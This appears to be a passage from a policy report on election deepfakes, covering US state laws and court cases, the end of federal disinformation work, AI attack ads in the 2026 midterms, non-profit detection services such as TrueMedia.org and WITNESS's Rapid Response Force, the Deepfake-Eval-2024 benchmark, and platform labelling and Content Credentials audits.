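Minnesota's law makes sharing election deepfakes a crime in some circumstances, yet it has lasted longer than California's milder laws. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for an injunction in September 2024. A federal judge refused, and in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit appeal court found no abuse of discretion, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). That decision concerned only emergency relief, so whether the law is constitutional remains open. The trial judge excluded a declaration submitted for the state by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, which contained citations that a chatbot had invented.

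X brought its own case. The court put X's constitutional claims on hold while the Kohls appeal was pending but let its Section 230 claim proceed, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino then found X had no standing to bring that claim. She reasoned that the law punishes people who knowingly spread a deepfake in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and X had offered no evidence that it ever did so. FindLaw concludes that users may face charges under the law but the platform will not.

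| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who distributes a deceptive clip | Platforms with a million Californian users | Anyone who shares a deepfake to sway an election |
| Who judges the clip first | A court, after an official or recipient sues | The platform, after a user reports it | Police and prosecutors |
| Result so far | Blocked for three plaintiffs under the First Amendment | Blocked under Section 230, with an appeal pending | In force, with its constitutionality undecided |

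Narrower disclosure laws, such as those Wisconsin and Florida passed in 2024, have attracted less litigation. Wisconsin requires campaign committees to say when an audio or video ad contains AI-generated content, with a fine of up to $1,000 per violation. Florida requires a disclaimer on political ads that use AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the ad is intended to hurt a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot question. Both laws appear to remain in force. They apply to political advertising, where voters already expect to read who paid, and neither requires platforms to remove anything.

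Even these laws could be struck down. Mendez noted that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to any rule that compels non-commercial speech, including a "pure transparency" rule. California had asked for the more lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, and Mendez refused partly because the plaintiffs were comedians. A party committee that bought television time would have a weaker case, because its ad must already identify the sponsor and another line would not spoil its message as it could spoil a comedian's.

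### The federal withdrawal

Until 2025, federal agencies did a limited kind of authentication, mostly when they suspected a foreign government. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. It was staged, so a deepfake detector would have had nothing to find. The county's election board, which knew its own envelopes, said the same day that the envelopes and other materials were not genuine. A day later the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had intelligence sources, said that Russian actors had made the video.

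President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, gave the reason for ending such work, saying that the previous administration had used the fight against misinformation as a cover for suppressing Americans' speech, often by pressuring platforms. Three offices that had worked on foreign or election disinformation then closed or stopped work.

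On 5 February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had existed since 2017. Her memo to Justice Department staff cited more pressing priorities and the risk of "further weaponization". Nine days later, CISA's acting director told staff in a memo that the agency would pause its election security work for a review. The agency also stopped funding a centre through which local election offices shared warnings about threats. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, had told senators in January that CISA had strayed far from its mission by getting involved in misinformation.

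The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked and countered foreign propaganda abroad, lost its legal authority in December 2024 when Congress did not renew it. On 16 April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the small office that succeeded it, saying it had spent millions of dollars to silence Americans. Republicans objected that the centre had funded groups whose ratings of news sites hurt conservative outlets at home.

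The censorship charge has some basis in CISA's case. During the 2020 election the agency forwarded local officials' reports of false posts to platforms, a practice it called switchboarding. A company that receives such a message from a government department may feel it has little choice, even if it is told it can decide for itself. But CISA had dropped the practice before the 2022 midterms, so the programme the administration was closing down by 2025 no longer did what the administration objected to most.

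Election administrators responded mainly by defending CISA's security work. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members come from both parties, wrote to Noem in February 2025 to ask that CISA keep the services states relied on, including system assessments and warnings about attacks. The request didn't defend federal involvement in deciding what was true online. The two sides could have agreed to keep the security work and end the contact with platforms about posts. The pause affected both kinds of work, and the loss falls hardest on small counties with no security staff.

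### Government contact with platforms

The Supreme Court considered that contact in *Murthy v. Missouri* but set no limits on it. Two Republican-led states and five social media users said that the White House, the FBI, CISA and other agencies had pushed platforms into removing posts about the pandemic and the 2020 election. Lower courts agreed and restricted what officials could say to the companies. On 26 June 2024 the Court reversed them by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

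Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can fix. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often begun before the officials contacted them. The plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular government requests, or show that their posts would probably be removed again because of such requests. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the officials' persistent demands amounted to coercion.

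The ruling left officials free to talk to platforms but gave them no clear rules for doing so. In the same term, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* confirmed that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. The difficult cases are requests that go further than a polite report but stop short of a threat. The Philippine election commission's 1,326 removal requests to Meta would be hard to repeat in the United States, because a court might treat each one as pressure from a regulator. A user would struggle to challenge them, though, because *Murthy* requires proof that the request, rather than the company's own judgment, caused the removal.

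Universities had done some of this monitoring outside government. In 2020 researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington formed the Election Integrity Partnership with two other organisations. They collected reports of misleading election posts, some of them from officials, and passed the serious ones to platforms. The partnership reported 4,832 links, and the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of them. That share fits Barrett's view that the companies made their own decisions. Republican members of the House Judiciary Committee nevertheless accused the partnership of laundering government censorship through universities, and demanded its records.

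Private plaintiffs sued as well. By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had led the work, had lost its founder and much of its staff. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its child safety work would continue, but its election monitoring ended. Researchers at the University of Washington kept studying rumours through the 2024 election. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, which made such work harder to fund.

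The critics had a fair point about independence. A group that takes reports from state officials and forwards them to platforms is partly doing the state's work, whoever pays its staff. The group could have answered the criticism by publishing each report as it made it, including who had asked for it. The subpoenas and lawsuits did not lead to that transparency, and other universities learned from them that monitoring an election could mean years of legal fees.

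### The November 2026 midterms

By the midterms, no federal office or national university project was ready to assess suspicious campaign clips. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that had offered free detection in 2024, had also closed. The best-documented synthetic media came from the campaigns and their allies, who used it openly.

In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. It showed him saying words he had used in a real interview about the government shutdown, but never on camera. A month later, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, went further and invented the words. Its deepfake of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, made him appear to say that he had seen a farm only on Instagram.

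Later ads relied on invented scenes as much as invented speech. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card. AI allowed Republican advertisers to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). An ad in the Maine governor's race targeted a Republican candidate, showing him holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

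Newsrooms and the Wesleyan Media Project identified most of the ads. The project's researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI images in the ads they were already tracking. This method finds ads that are labelled, newsworthy or obvious, but the project's co-director, Michael Franz, acknowledges in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that it misses subtler uses. Greenwood found that 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because searching for disclaimers turns up a disproportionate number of labelled ads. Even at 27%, about 160 of the ads had no disclaimer.

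Counts like these were published weeks apart, which suits research but is too slow for a voter who has just seen an ad. PolitiFact and The Texas Tribune checked individual ads and published reasons that readers could verify. It is unclear how long these checks usually took or how many of the ads got one. Most of the 220 ads had a known sponsor, so a reporter could ask the sponsor about them. PolitiFact asked Citizens for Sanity about its Talarico ads and got no reply.

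Few people who could stop an ad had reason to do so. Federal law forbids television and radio stations to censor a candidate's own ads, so a station would have to broadcast one even if it knew the candidate had faked an opponent's words. Stations may refuse ads from outside groups and can be sued for defamation over them, which gives the target's lawyers some leverage. Online platforms applied their own rules. YouTube, for instance, put an "altered or synthetic content" notice on the Harris parody, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. It is unclear whether any prosecutor or candidate used a state deepfake law against a midterm ad.

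### What a state operator would have added

A public laboratory would have made as little difference to the party-made ads as to the parties' videos in India. Voters needed to learn which ads were synthetic and whether the words were real. A disclosure law with meaningful fines could help them identify synthetic ads, and reporters could check the words against a transcript. A $1,000 fine is trivial beside the cost of these ads, which averaged more than $600,000 each, based on the project's October total of $137 million.

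The lack of an operator matters more for anonymous clips. If Venn's recording had surfaced in an American county race, she could have called a local newspaper, complained to the platform or hired a lawyer. No public office would have been obliged to examine the file before Sunday, and many counties no longer have a newspaper with the staff to try. The other serious gap is in dealing with foreign material. A newsroom can show that a video is false, as Bucks County's clerks did, but it cannot intercept its makers' messages. After 2025 the government still had intelligence agencies that could, but it had closed the FBI team whose job was to turn such findings into election warnings.

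The gap also prevented some harm. Kohls's parody stayed online, although California's governor had said it should be illegal. If American officials treated a satirist as Taiwan's police treated Wei Chun-yu, the satirist could sue and would have a good chance of winning. A federal office ruling on authenticity in 2026 would have answered to President Trump, whose party's advertisers were paying for about four-fifths of the AI ads. Trump had also dismissed a real photograph of a Harris crowd as fake. The office's officials could have called a genuine recording synthetic, giving the liar's dividend government backing.

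These dangers come from giving one set of political appointees the final word on clips of candidates. They are much smaller when election officials speak about matters they control. A county clerk can say whether a ballot envelope is genuine or a polling place has moved, show the evidence the same afternoon, and leave the platforms to decide what to do with the post. Mendez thought a narrow ban might even be defensible there, because a false polling date, unlike an unflattering imitation of a candidate, can be proven false.

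## Non-profit detection services: TrueMedia.org and the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

During the 2024 campaign, TrueMedia.org offered American newsrooms a free detector that ran suspicious files through many detection models at once. It closed in January 2025. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights group WITNESS launched in 2023, takes far fewer cases and sends them to forensic experts. Neither service could make a platform act on its opinion of a clip.

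### How TrueMedia.org worked

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, founded TrueMedia.org as a project for the 2024 elections. It opened to journalists and fact-checkers that April and to the public in September. Users submitted content by pasting a link to a post, uploading a file, or tagging a bot on X.

GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector* describes a team of about 15, including volunteers and interns, that had built six detection models. According to ZDNet's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*, the group also paid companies such as Reality Defender and Sensity to run their own detectors on the same files, because Etzioni thought no single model would catch everything. TrueMedia advertised an accuracy of over 90%, but it is unclear how the group measured this figure or how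 often a person reviewed a result before the user saw it.

*We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) reports that TrueMedia.org's system processed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips. That is over 200 a day for about nine months, whereas India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit reported reviewing "hundreds" of files in 2024. The total includes everything the system processed, so it doesn't show how many items were fake or related to an election.

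Uber co-founder Garrett Camp paid for TrueMedia.org's entire first year, according to Kim's *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*. Etzioni told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service was one reason for closing it. The group had considered raising more money, and also becoming a company, which didn't fit its charter. Etzioni also admitted that the "tsunami of disinformation" he had feared never came, though he still thought society was unprepared for a large attack.

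On 27 January 2025, two weeks after the service ended, TrueMedia published its detection models, its website code and the X bot under a licence that allows commercial use, as *Open source release* (2025) explains. GeekWire reported that Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy then took over development and planned to bring the service back online later that year. It is unclear whether the school did so. The published code offers less than the original service because it lacks the commercial detectors, which belonged to the companies TrueMedia had paid.

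### Deepfake-Eval-2024

The files users submitted may have been more valuable than the code. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned them into a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Etzioni was one of the researchers, and Camp's foundation funded the work. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages, though almost 79% was in English. Someone had flagged every item as possibly manipulated, so the set is closer to what a hotline receives than to what a platform hosts.

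Three people experienced at spotting AI-made content and four research interns labelled the items. They looked for the original source, read published fact-checks and examined details such as whether the lips matched the words. They left out anything they could not classify. The team measured detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

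The table averages three open detectors for each type of media and shows the best commercial product beside them.

| Type | Open detectors on their original tests (AUC) | Open detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 (AUC) | Best commercial detector (AUC) | Its accuracy | Share of fakes it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% | 77% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% | 84% |
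| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores in their table imply a fall of about 41% for video. Either way, detectors that had looked nearly perfect in the laboratory did little better than chance. One image detector caught 99.9% of the fakes only because it labelled almost every image fake.

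The commercial products did much better, but none of the 22 reached 90% accuracy. Almost a quarter of the videos flagged by the best video detector were genuine. People already suspected every item in the test set, so the share of false alarms would be larger on a platform's whole feed. Newsrooms also cannot use the results to choose a product, because the vendors' contracts required the researchers to hide which company earned which score.

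Even these scores probably overstate the detectors' accuracy, because they leave out the items that nobody could classify, which included some of the hardest cases. The audio result is also partly circular. When the labellers could not trace a recording to a source, they marked it as fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. An untraced clone that the detectors missed would therefore not have counted as a fake.

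When the researchers retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best audio model's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.92 and its accuracy reached 86%, three points below the best commercial product. The researchers suggest that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data, which would make a shared public collection of real-world deepfakes unusually valuable. But the training and test clips came from the same year and the same sources, so the gain might not last once new generators appear.

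Even after retraining, audio models were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English and about 8% less accurate with background noise. Music reduced their accuracy by 18% and made them miss many more fakes. The 7% figure is an average over dozens of languages, so the loss in Cebuano or Tamil could be much larger.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

These scores are for the generators and detectors of 2024. Since then, video models such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 have produced longer, more coherent scenes with matching speech. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes problems the Force's experts met that year. Many detectors look for manipulated faces, so they are little use on footage of explosions. Detectors were also still unreliable on copies compressed by several platforms.

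The experts said their tools were less accurate on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked them. Human reviewers who did not know the language could not catch the tools' mistakes. Audio detection seems to be moving towards models that work equally well in any language, but Wojciak and anlen give no error rates to show how far this has progressed.

In Brazil, which holds elections in 2026, a study by the fact-checker Agência Lupa and the university FAAP found at least 40 viral political videos and images made with AI between February and June. Detection tools "frequently failed" to identify them, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). That account is a machine-written summary that omits the tools' names and failure rate, so it is only rough evidence that detection tools are unreliable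 during elections.

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases the Force analysed in its first two years, mainly because of heavy compression and unrepresentative training data. This is the best figure for messy files, but detectors would fail less often on an ordinary selection of clips, because journalists presumably sent the Force the ones they could not resolve themselves.

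### How the Force handles a case

When a journalist or fact-checker asks WITNESS for help with a clip, WITNESS sends it to several teams from universities and companies in the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The teams analyse it separately, and WITNESS rewrites their findings in plain language. The Force starts with experts, whereas India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit consults outside experts only after three detectors have flagged a clip. The Force is therefore less likely to dismiss a convincing voice clone before anyone has listened to it.

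In the pilot year, about 40 experts in 15 teams looked at dozens of clips, according to GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. They investigated six in depth, four of them audio. The project's manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that it mostly helped fact-checkers and local journalists with little access to detection tools, and was less likely to take requests from a newspaper such as The New York Times.

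WITNESS gives its later caseload only in percentages. Audio made up 64% of cases, video 31% and images 5%. Africa, Asia and Europe each sent 28% to 30%, and Latin America sent 14%. These shares would fit a total of 36 cases, or one or two a month, but that total is an inference and may leave out clips that needed little analysis. WITNESS calls the Force's work "timely", but it is unclear how many hours or days a case usually takes.

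### The recordings of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan

In April 2023, a year before India's general election, K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, released a noisy 26-second recording. In it, a voice like that of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, accused members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiaga Rajan called the clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated". He told people never to trust audio without an attributable source, and cited AI-made songs as evidence that voices had become easy to fake.

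On 25 April Annamalai released a second clip, longer and much clearer, in which the voice disparaged the DMK and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan blamed a "blackmail gang". Rest of World, a technology news site, sent both clips to the Force, which arranged three tests (*An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, 2023).

| Team | Method | First clip, 26 seconds | Second clip, 56 seconds |
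|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, an American AI company | Human listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiaga Rajan's public speeches | The start matched his voice and the rest matched less well, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, an American detection company | Audio models and human experts | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

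The agreement on the second clip is fairly strong evidence because the methods differed. The Naples researchers measured how much the voice in each clip differed from Thiaga Rajan's known voice, while the two companies looked for the traces that speech generators leave. DeepMedia reasoned that it would be extremely difficult for speech software of the time to produce English with that southern Indian accent so faithfully, but an expert could not rely on that argument after three more years of progress in voice cloning.

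The first clip should be labeled "undetermined" and the second "genuine". If a newspaper had reported only that experts were divided, Thiaga Rajan could have used doubts about the first clip to dismiss the second. His own published analysis of the first clip treated its distortions as signs of a deepfake, but compression can also distort a genuine recording. Annamalai could have helped by naming the source or handing over the original file. Neither man's office replied to Rest of World.

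This careful process was also slow. The article mentions events in May, so its findings probably reached readers weeks after the clips did. Mara Venn's voters would have had to choose without such findings. The Naples method might suit her case, because a candidate for governor has probably made enough speeches for comparison. The method failed for a local journalist in Venezuela who had too few public recordings, and a village chief could have the same problem.

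### Proving that a recording is real

By May 2026, about a third of the cases submitted to the Force involved authentic media that politicians or confused viewers had wrongly called AI-made, according to WITNESS (2026). In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate said someone had doctored a recording of his campaign speech. The Force's experts concluded that the recording was authentic, but found authenticity harder to demonstrate than manipulation would have been.

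Experts therefore look for positive evidence. In 2025, a recording appeared to capture former Bolivian president Evo Morales planning to disrupt an election. The Force received a copy made by recording the audio as it played on another device, which removed much of what detectors need. A linguist and native Spanish speaker helped confirm that the recording was real by studying the rhythm and grammar of the speech. For another leaked Bolivian recording, one team cloned the voice of the businessman it supposedly featured and compared the clone with the leak.

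Human experts also caught false positives. A detector wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president before the last general election, and the experts corrected the error. In Georgia, a detector flagged prosecutors' video evidence against protesters because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle to point out something relevant to the case. A police officer who saw only the detector's score could easily have discarded genuine evidence.

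### WITNESS's criteria for a useful detector

WITNESS turned these experiences into a checklist for detection tools. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) organises the checklist under six criteria, and the table gives an example of the Force's cases or feedback behind each criterion.

| Criterion | What to ask about a tool | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions | Does it work on noisy, compressed files? | Tools could not assess a blurry video that seemed to show the Philippine president snorting cocaine |
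| Explanation | Does it show its evidence and limits? | Fact-checkers struggled to interpret confidence scores |
| Access | Can the intended users afford and operate it? | One voice tool required knowledge of the programming language Python |
| Fairness | Does it work across languages and skin colours? | Darker skin and compression hindered detection in a video of a Ghanaian politician |
| Durability | Who updates it, and who withdraws it when updates stop? | Some teams adapted their models to noise after cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
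| Fit with other checks | Does it support an investigation rather than replace one? | Detectors disagreed about a photo of a Ukrainian soldier, and manual checks showed that it was authentic |

The red X that Philippine officials demonstrated in 2025 would score poorly on explanation, because under the checklist developers should avoid simple labels such as "real" and "fake". The checklist's questions would be useful to an election commission choosing software, but developers complete it themselves, earning three points for each "yes" and one for a "no" with a reason. The questions cover whether developers tested the tool on real cases and documented the results, but there is no maximum error rate, so a conscientious company with a poor detector could score well.

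Anlen and Wojciak also warn that publishing a detector's exact training data and methods would help people evade it, so they recommend publishing only general information. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from inspecting the tool thoroughly. A test like Deepfake-Eval-2024 partly solves the problem because the vendors didn't see the test clips in advance. It would help more if buyers insisted on contracts that let the testers publish each product's score.

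### Donors, vendors and volunteers

TrueMedia was quick to set up and easy to close because it relied on a single donor. Its service ended four months before the Philippines voted in May 2025. The open code did not fully replace the service, since newsrooms must pay for computers and engineers to run it. WITNESS's durability criterion calls for withdrawing detectors that nobody maintains, but TrueMedia published its 2024 models for anyone to reuse. It would have been better to release them with a clear expiry date and a recommendation to retrain them.

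TrueMedia and the Force have used overlapping commercial tools. Reality Defender ran files for TrueMedia and tested the Thiaga Rajan clips for the Force. Hive, whose scores VERA Files has published in the Philippines, was also a TrueMedia partner. Logically Facts reported that the Force used DeepMedia's detectors to examine the fake Swati Maliwal phone call from India's 2024 election. Two services that agree may therefore be repeating the same company's mistake. Services should name the products behind each verdict so that fact-checkers can seek a second opinion from someone who uses different ones.

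The companies have interests of their own. Rest of World reported that DeepMedia both generates and detects AI media, and that the American defence department used its detectors on material from Russia and China. These interests gave DeepMedia no obvious reason to favour either side in Tamil Nadu, but its defence work would matter if the Force had to judge a recording that embarrassed the Pentagon. WITNESS could then ask a university team instead.

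The Force's experts volunteer their time and computing power, which keeps costs low and makes the panel hard for any one government to capture. But volunteers can decline work. Some turned down files whose quality was too poor for a reliable answer, and some chose not to watch extremely graphic footage and relied on the software's results. WITNESS's *Expression of interest* form made expansion depend on available resources and the capacity of its partners. Nobody has to be on duty the weekend before a vote. Paying two or three teams to stay available for the last two weeks of a campaign would address this problem more directly than recruiting another forty volunteers.

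The Force also lets the journalists who ask for help decide whether to publish its findings. Anlen told GIJN that they could do whatever they wished with the analysis. This protects newsrooms from interference, but an outlet could withhold a finding that a recording damaging to its preferred candidate was genuine. WITNESS could publish every verdict after a short delay, except when doing so would endanger someone.

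WITNESS's *News and Events* reports that it launched its first regional Force in Brazil on 24 September, before the October 2026 election, with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts. Local reviewers can recognise an accent or a joke that a team in Naples would miss. It is unclear how many clips they handled before the vote. Fakes had begun to spread months before the launch, including at least 50 TikTok videos in which invented voters gave their opinions of two presidential candidates.

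## Platforms as operators: labels, shared standards and likeness tools

TrueMedia.org and the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force could tell a newsroom that a clip was fake, but the company hosting the clip decided whether it stayed up. That company can also do most of the other jobs, since it defines forbidden media in its terms of use, holds the uploaded file, chooses what to tell viewers and hears complaints from users whose posts it has removed. It also funds this work and can withdraw the funding.

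### What happens to an upload

The easiest way for a platform to identify synthetic uploads is to require creators to label them. TikTok has required labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video for several years, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). People who mean to deceive won't comply, so platforms also look for marks that AI generators add to files. These are either Content Credentials or invisible watermarks, which are faint patterns in the pixels or sound that software can read. If a file has no marks, the platform can still run a detector on it, but scanning every upload produces a high rate of false alarms.

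A mark is strong evidence that AI was used on a file, because a genuine recording is unlikely to pick one up by accident. But it can overstate how much AI was used, since editing software may attach the same mark after a small AI retouch. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" in 2024 after photographers complained about labels on real photos, according to SocialPilot's *How LinkedIn, Instagram, YouTube, and TikTok Are Downranking AI Slop*. The new wording is safer but less useful, because it doesn't tell a voter whether someone removed a lamp post from the picture or invented the whole scene.

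A platform that identifies synthetic media can label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. Meta says a label alone doesn't reduce a post's reach. Other companies have started to limit the reach of AI-made content. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that in August 2026 Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-made videos in Spotlight, its video feed. In January that year, YouTube closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers in total under its policy on "inauthentic content".

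These rules target mass-produced filler, which overlaps only partly with election deception. A cloned voice played over a real photograph of Mara Venn might escape a rule about wholly synthetic video, while a party's honestly labelled cartoon could lose its audience under the same rule.

### The accord of February 2024

On 16 February 2024, technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X announced a joint promise at the Munich Security Conference, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). The accord covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake a candidate or election official, or that misinform people about how to vote. It acknowledges cheapfakes but makes no specific promises about them.

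The companies made eight commitments, which ran only "through 2024". They agreed to develop watermarks and other provenance technology, assess their models for election risks, and try to detect deceptive material on their platforms and deal with it "appropriately", with care for satire and political expression. They also agreed to share tools with one another, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education.

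Much of the accord's wording is weak. The companies were "seeking to" detect deceptive clips, and only those intended for public distribution. A fake of Venn's voice that spread through private messaging groups would have met the accord's definition but fallen outside its commitment on detection. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) noted that the accord didn't ban deceptive content and largely described work already under way.

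The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) is the main assessment of what followed. It compares what the 27 signatories reported in answer to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's own website, and in reply to a request from the centre. About 85% answered the senator, but fewer than half used either of the other two opportunities. When companies reported, they addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments on average.

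Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported progress on several commitments. In an unusually concrete reply to Warner, Google cited a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. The researchers accepted the companies' accounts without checking them, so the scores reflect how fully each company described its work, and a poor score may only mean that a company didn't reply.

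The accord gave nobody outside the companies a right to check whether they had kept their commitments. The Brennan Center suggested that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts. That would cost the companies little and would have helped in 2024, when the public had no agreed way to measure compliance.

### How Content Credentials get lost

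The accord's promises about provenance are easier to test, because anyone can post a marked file and see whether a label appears. For the label to appear, several companies must each do their part in sequence.

The camera or AI generator needs a certificate, a digital document showing that a recognised authority has approved the product. The product then signs a record for each file, such as "Created using Generative AI", and editing programs can add to it. When someone posts the file, the platform has to read the record, decide whether it trusts the signer, and show viewers a label based on the record. Ideally the platform also keeps the record attached, so that a journalist who downloads the file can inspect it.

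The record can disappear at any of these points. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora attached credentials in its app but not in the version sold to software developers. Platforms usually compress uploads. Even a small change breaks the match between file and signature, so a platform that compresses a video has to sign a new entry or discard the old record. Signing again is feasible, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes a content delivery network (a service that stores copies of web pages near their readers) that automatically updates the record whenever it resizes an image.

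Viewers may never see a record even if it survives. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped create the standard, told Indicator, a publication on online deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

A partial remedy is to hide a watermark in the picture that points to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. C2PA's *FAQs* call these credentials "durable". They are more durable than ordinary ones, but EBU (2026), a review of detection tools for European broadcasters, found that Google's watermark reader failed on a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's reader missed some of the company's own images once they were cropped.

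The losses at each step compound. As a hypothetical example, if generators mark 80% of synthetic clips, 80% of those marks reach the platform intact, and the platform reads and displays 80% of those, only about 51% of synthetic clips end up with a label.

### What the audits found

Some outsiders have tested the labels by posting AI-made material and counting how many posts were labelled, while AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked at what other people had posted.

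| Audit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | Only YouTube disclosed it, and all eight stripped the credentials |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 labelled (33%), with Pinterest best at 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |
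| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI imagery in search results on TikTok and Instagram | About half labelled on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |

The Post's test was very small, and YouTube's disclosure appeared only to viewers who opened the video's description. Indicator's audits are much better for comparing platforms. AI Forensics comes closest to measuring what users see, but it found only 13 such posts on Instagram, so the 23% is three posts. In India, The Quint found no labels on the 19 AI election videos it collected.

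These tests favored the platforms. For its second audit, Indicator used generators from Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the C2PA steering committee. Someone faking a confession from Venn can choose software that leaves no marks, and a platform that relied on them would not label the fake, however well it read marks.

The failures also don't seem to be caused by a technical limit. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that in the March audit LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. OpenAI had marked its output consistently, whereas Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own AI site. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October, which suggests that the audits, or upcoming laws in California and the European Union, had some effect.

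A second weakness of the evidence, and one that matters more for elections, is that the published rates count only synthetic files that went without a label. They don't measure how often a platform puts an AI label on genuine footage, the mistake that would hurt the waiter who recorded Venn. An auditor could measure this by posting a few hundred ordinary phone recordings, some retouched or badly compressed, alongside the synthetic ones.

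Some companies now also offer the public their own checking tools. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 companies that make AI media and found that seven had no dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of new legal requirements. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every test image from its parent company's generator. Most such tools also recognise only their own company's output. A reporter with the Venn recording would have to try one website after another, and even if none of them flagged it, the voice could still have been cloned with a generator that nobody had thought to check.

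### Who decides which signers count

A valid signature doesn't establish that the signer can be trusted, so C2PA uses a trust list. It names the certification authorities that may issue certificates to cameras, editing programs and AI generators. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded group that promotes the standard, approved checking software must consult this list to decide whether a certificate is valid. A generator whose certificate comes from any other issuer can still sign its files, but the software won't treat the signature as trusted.

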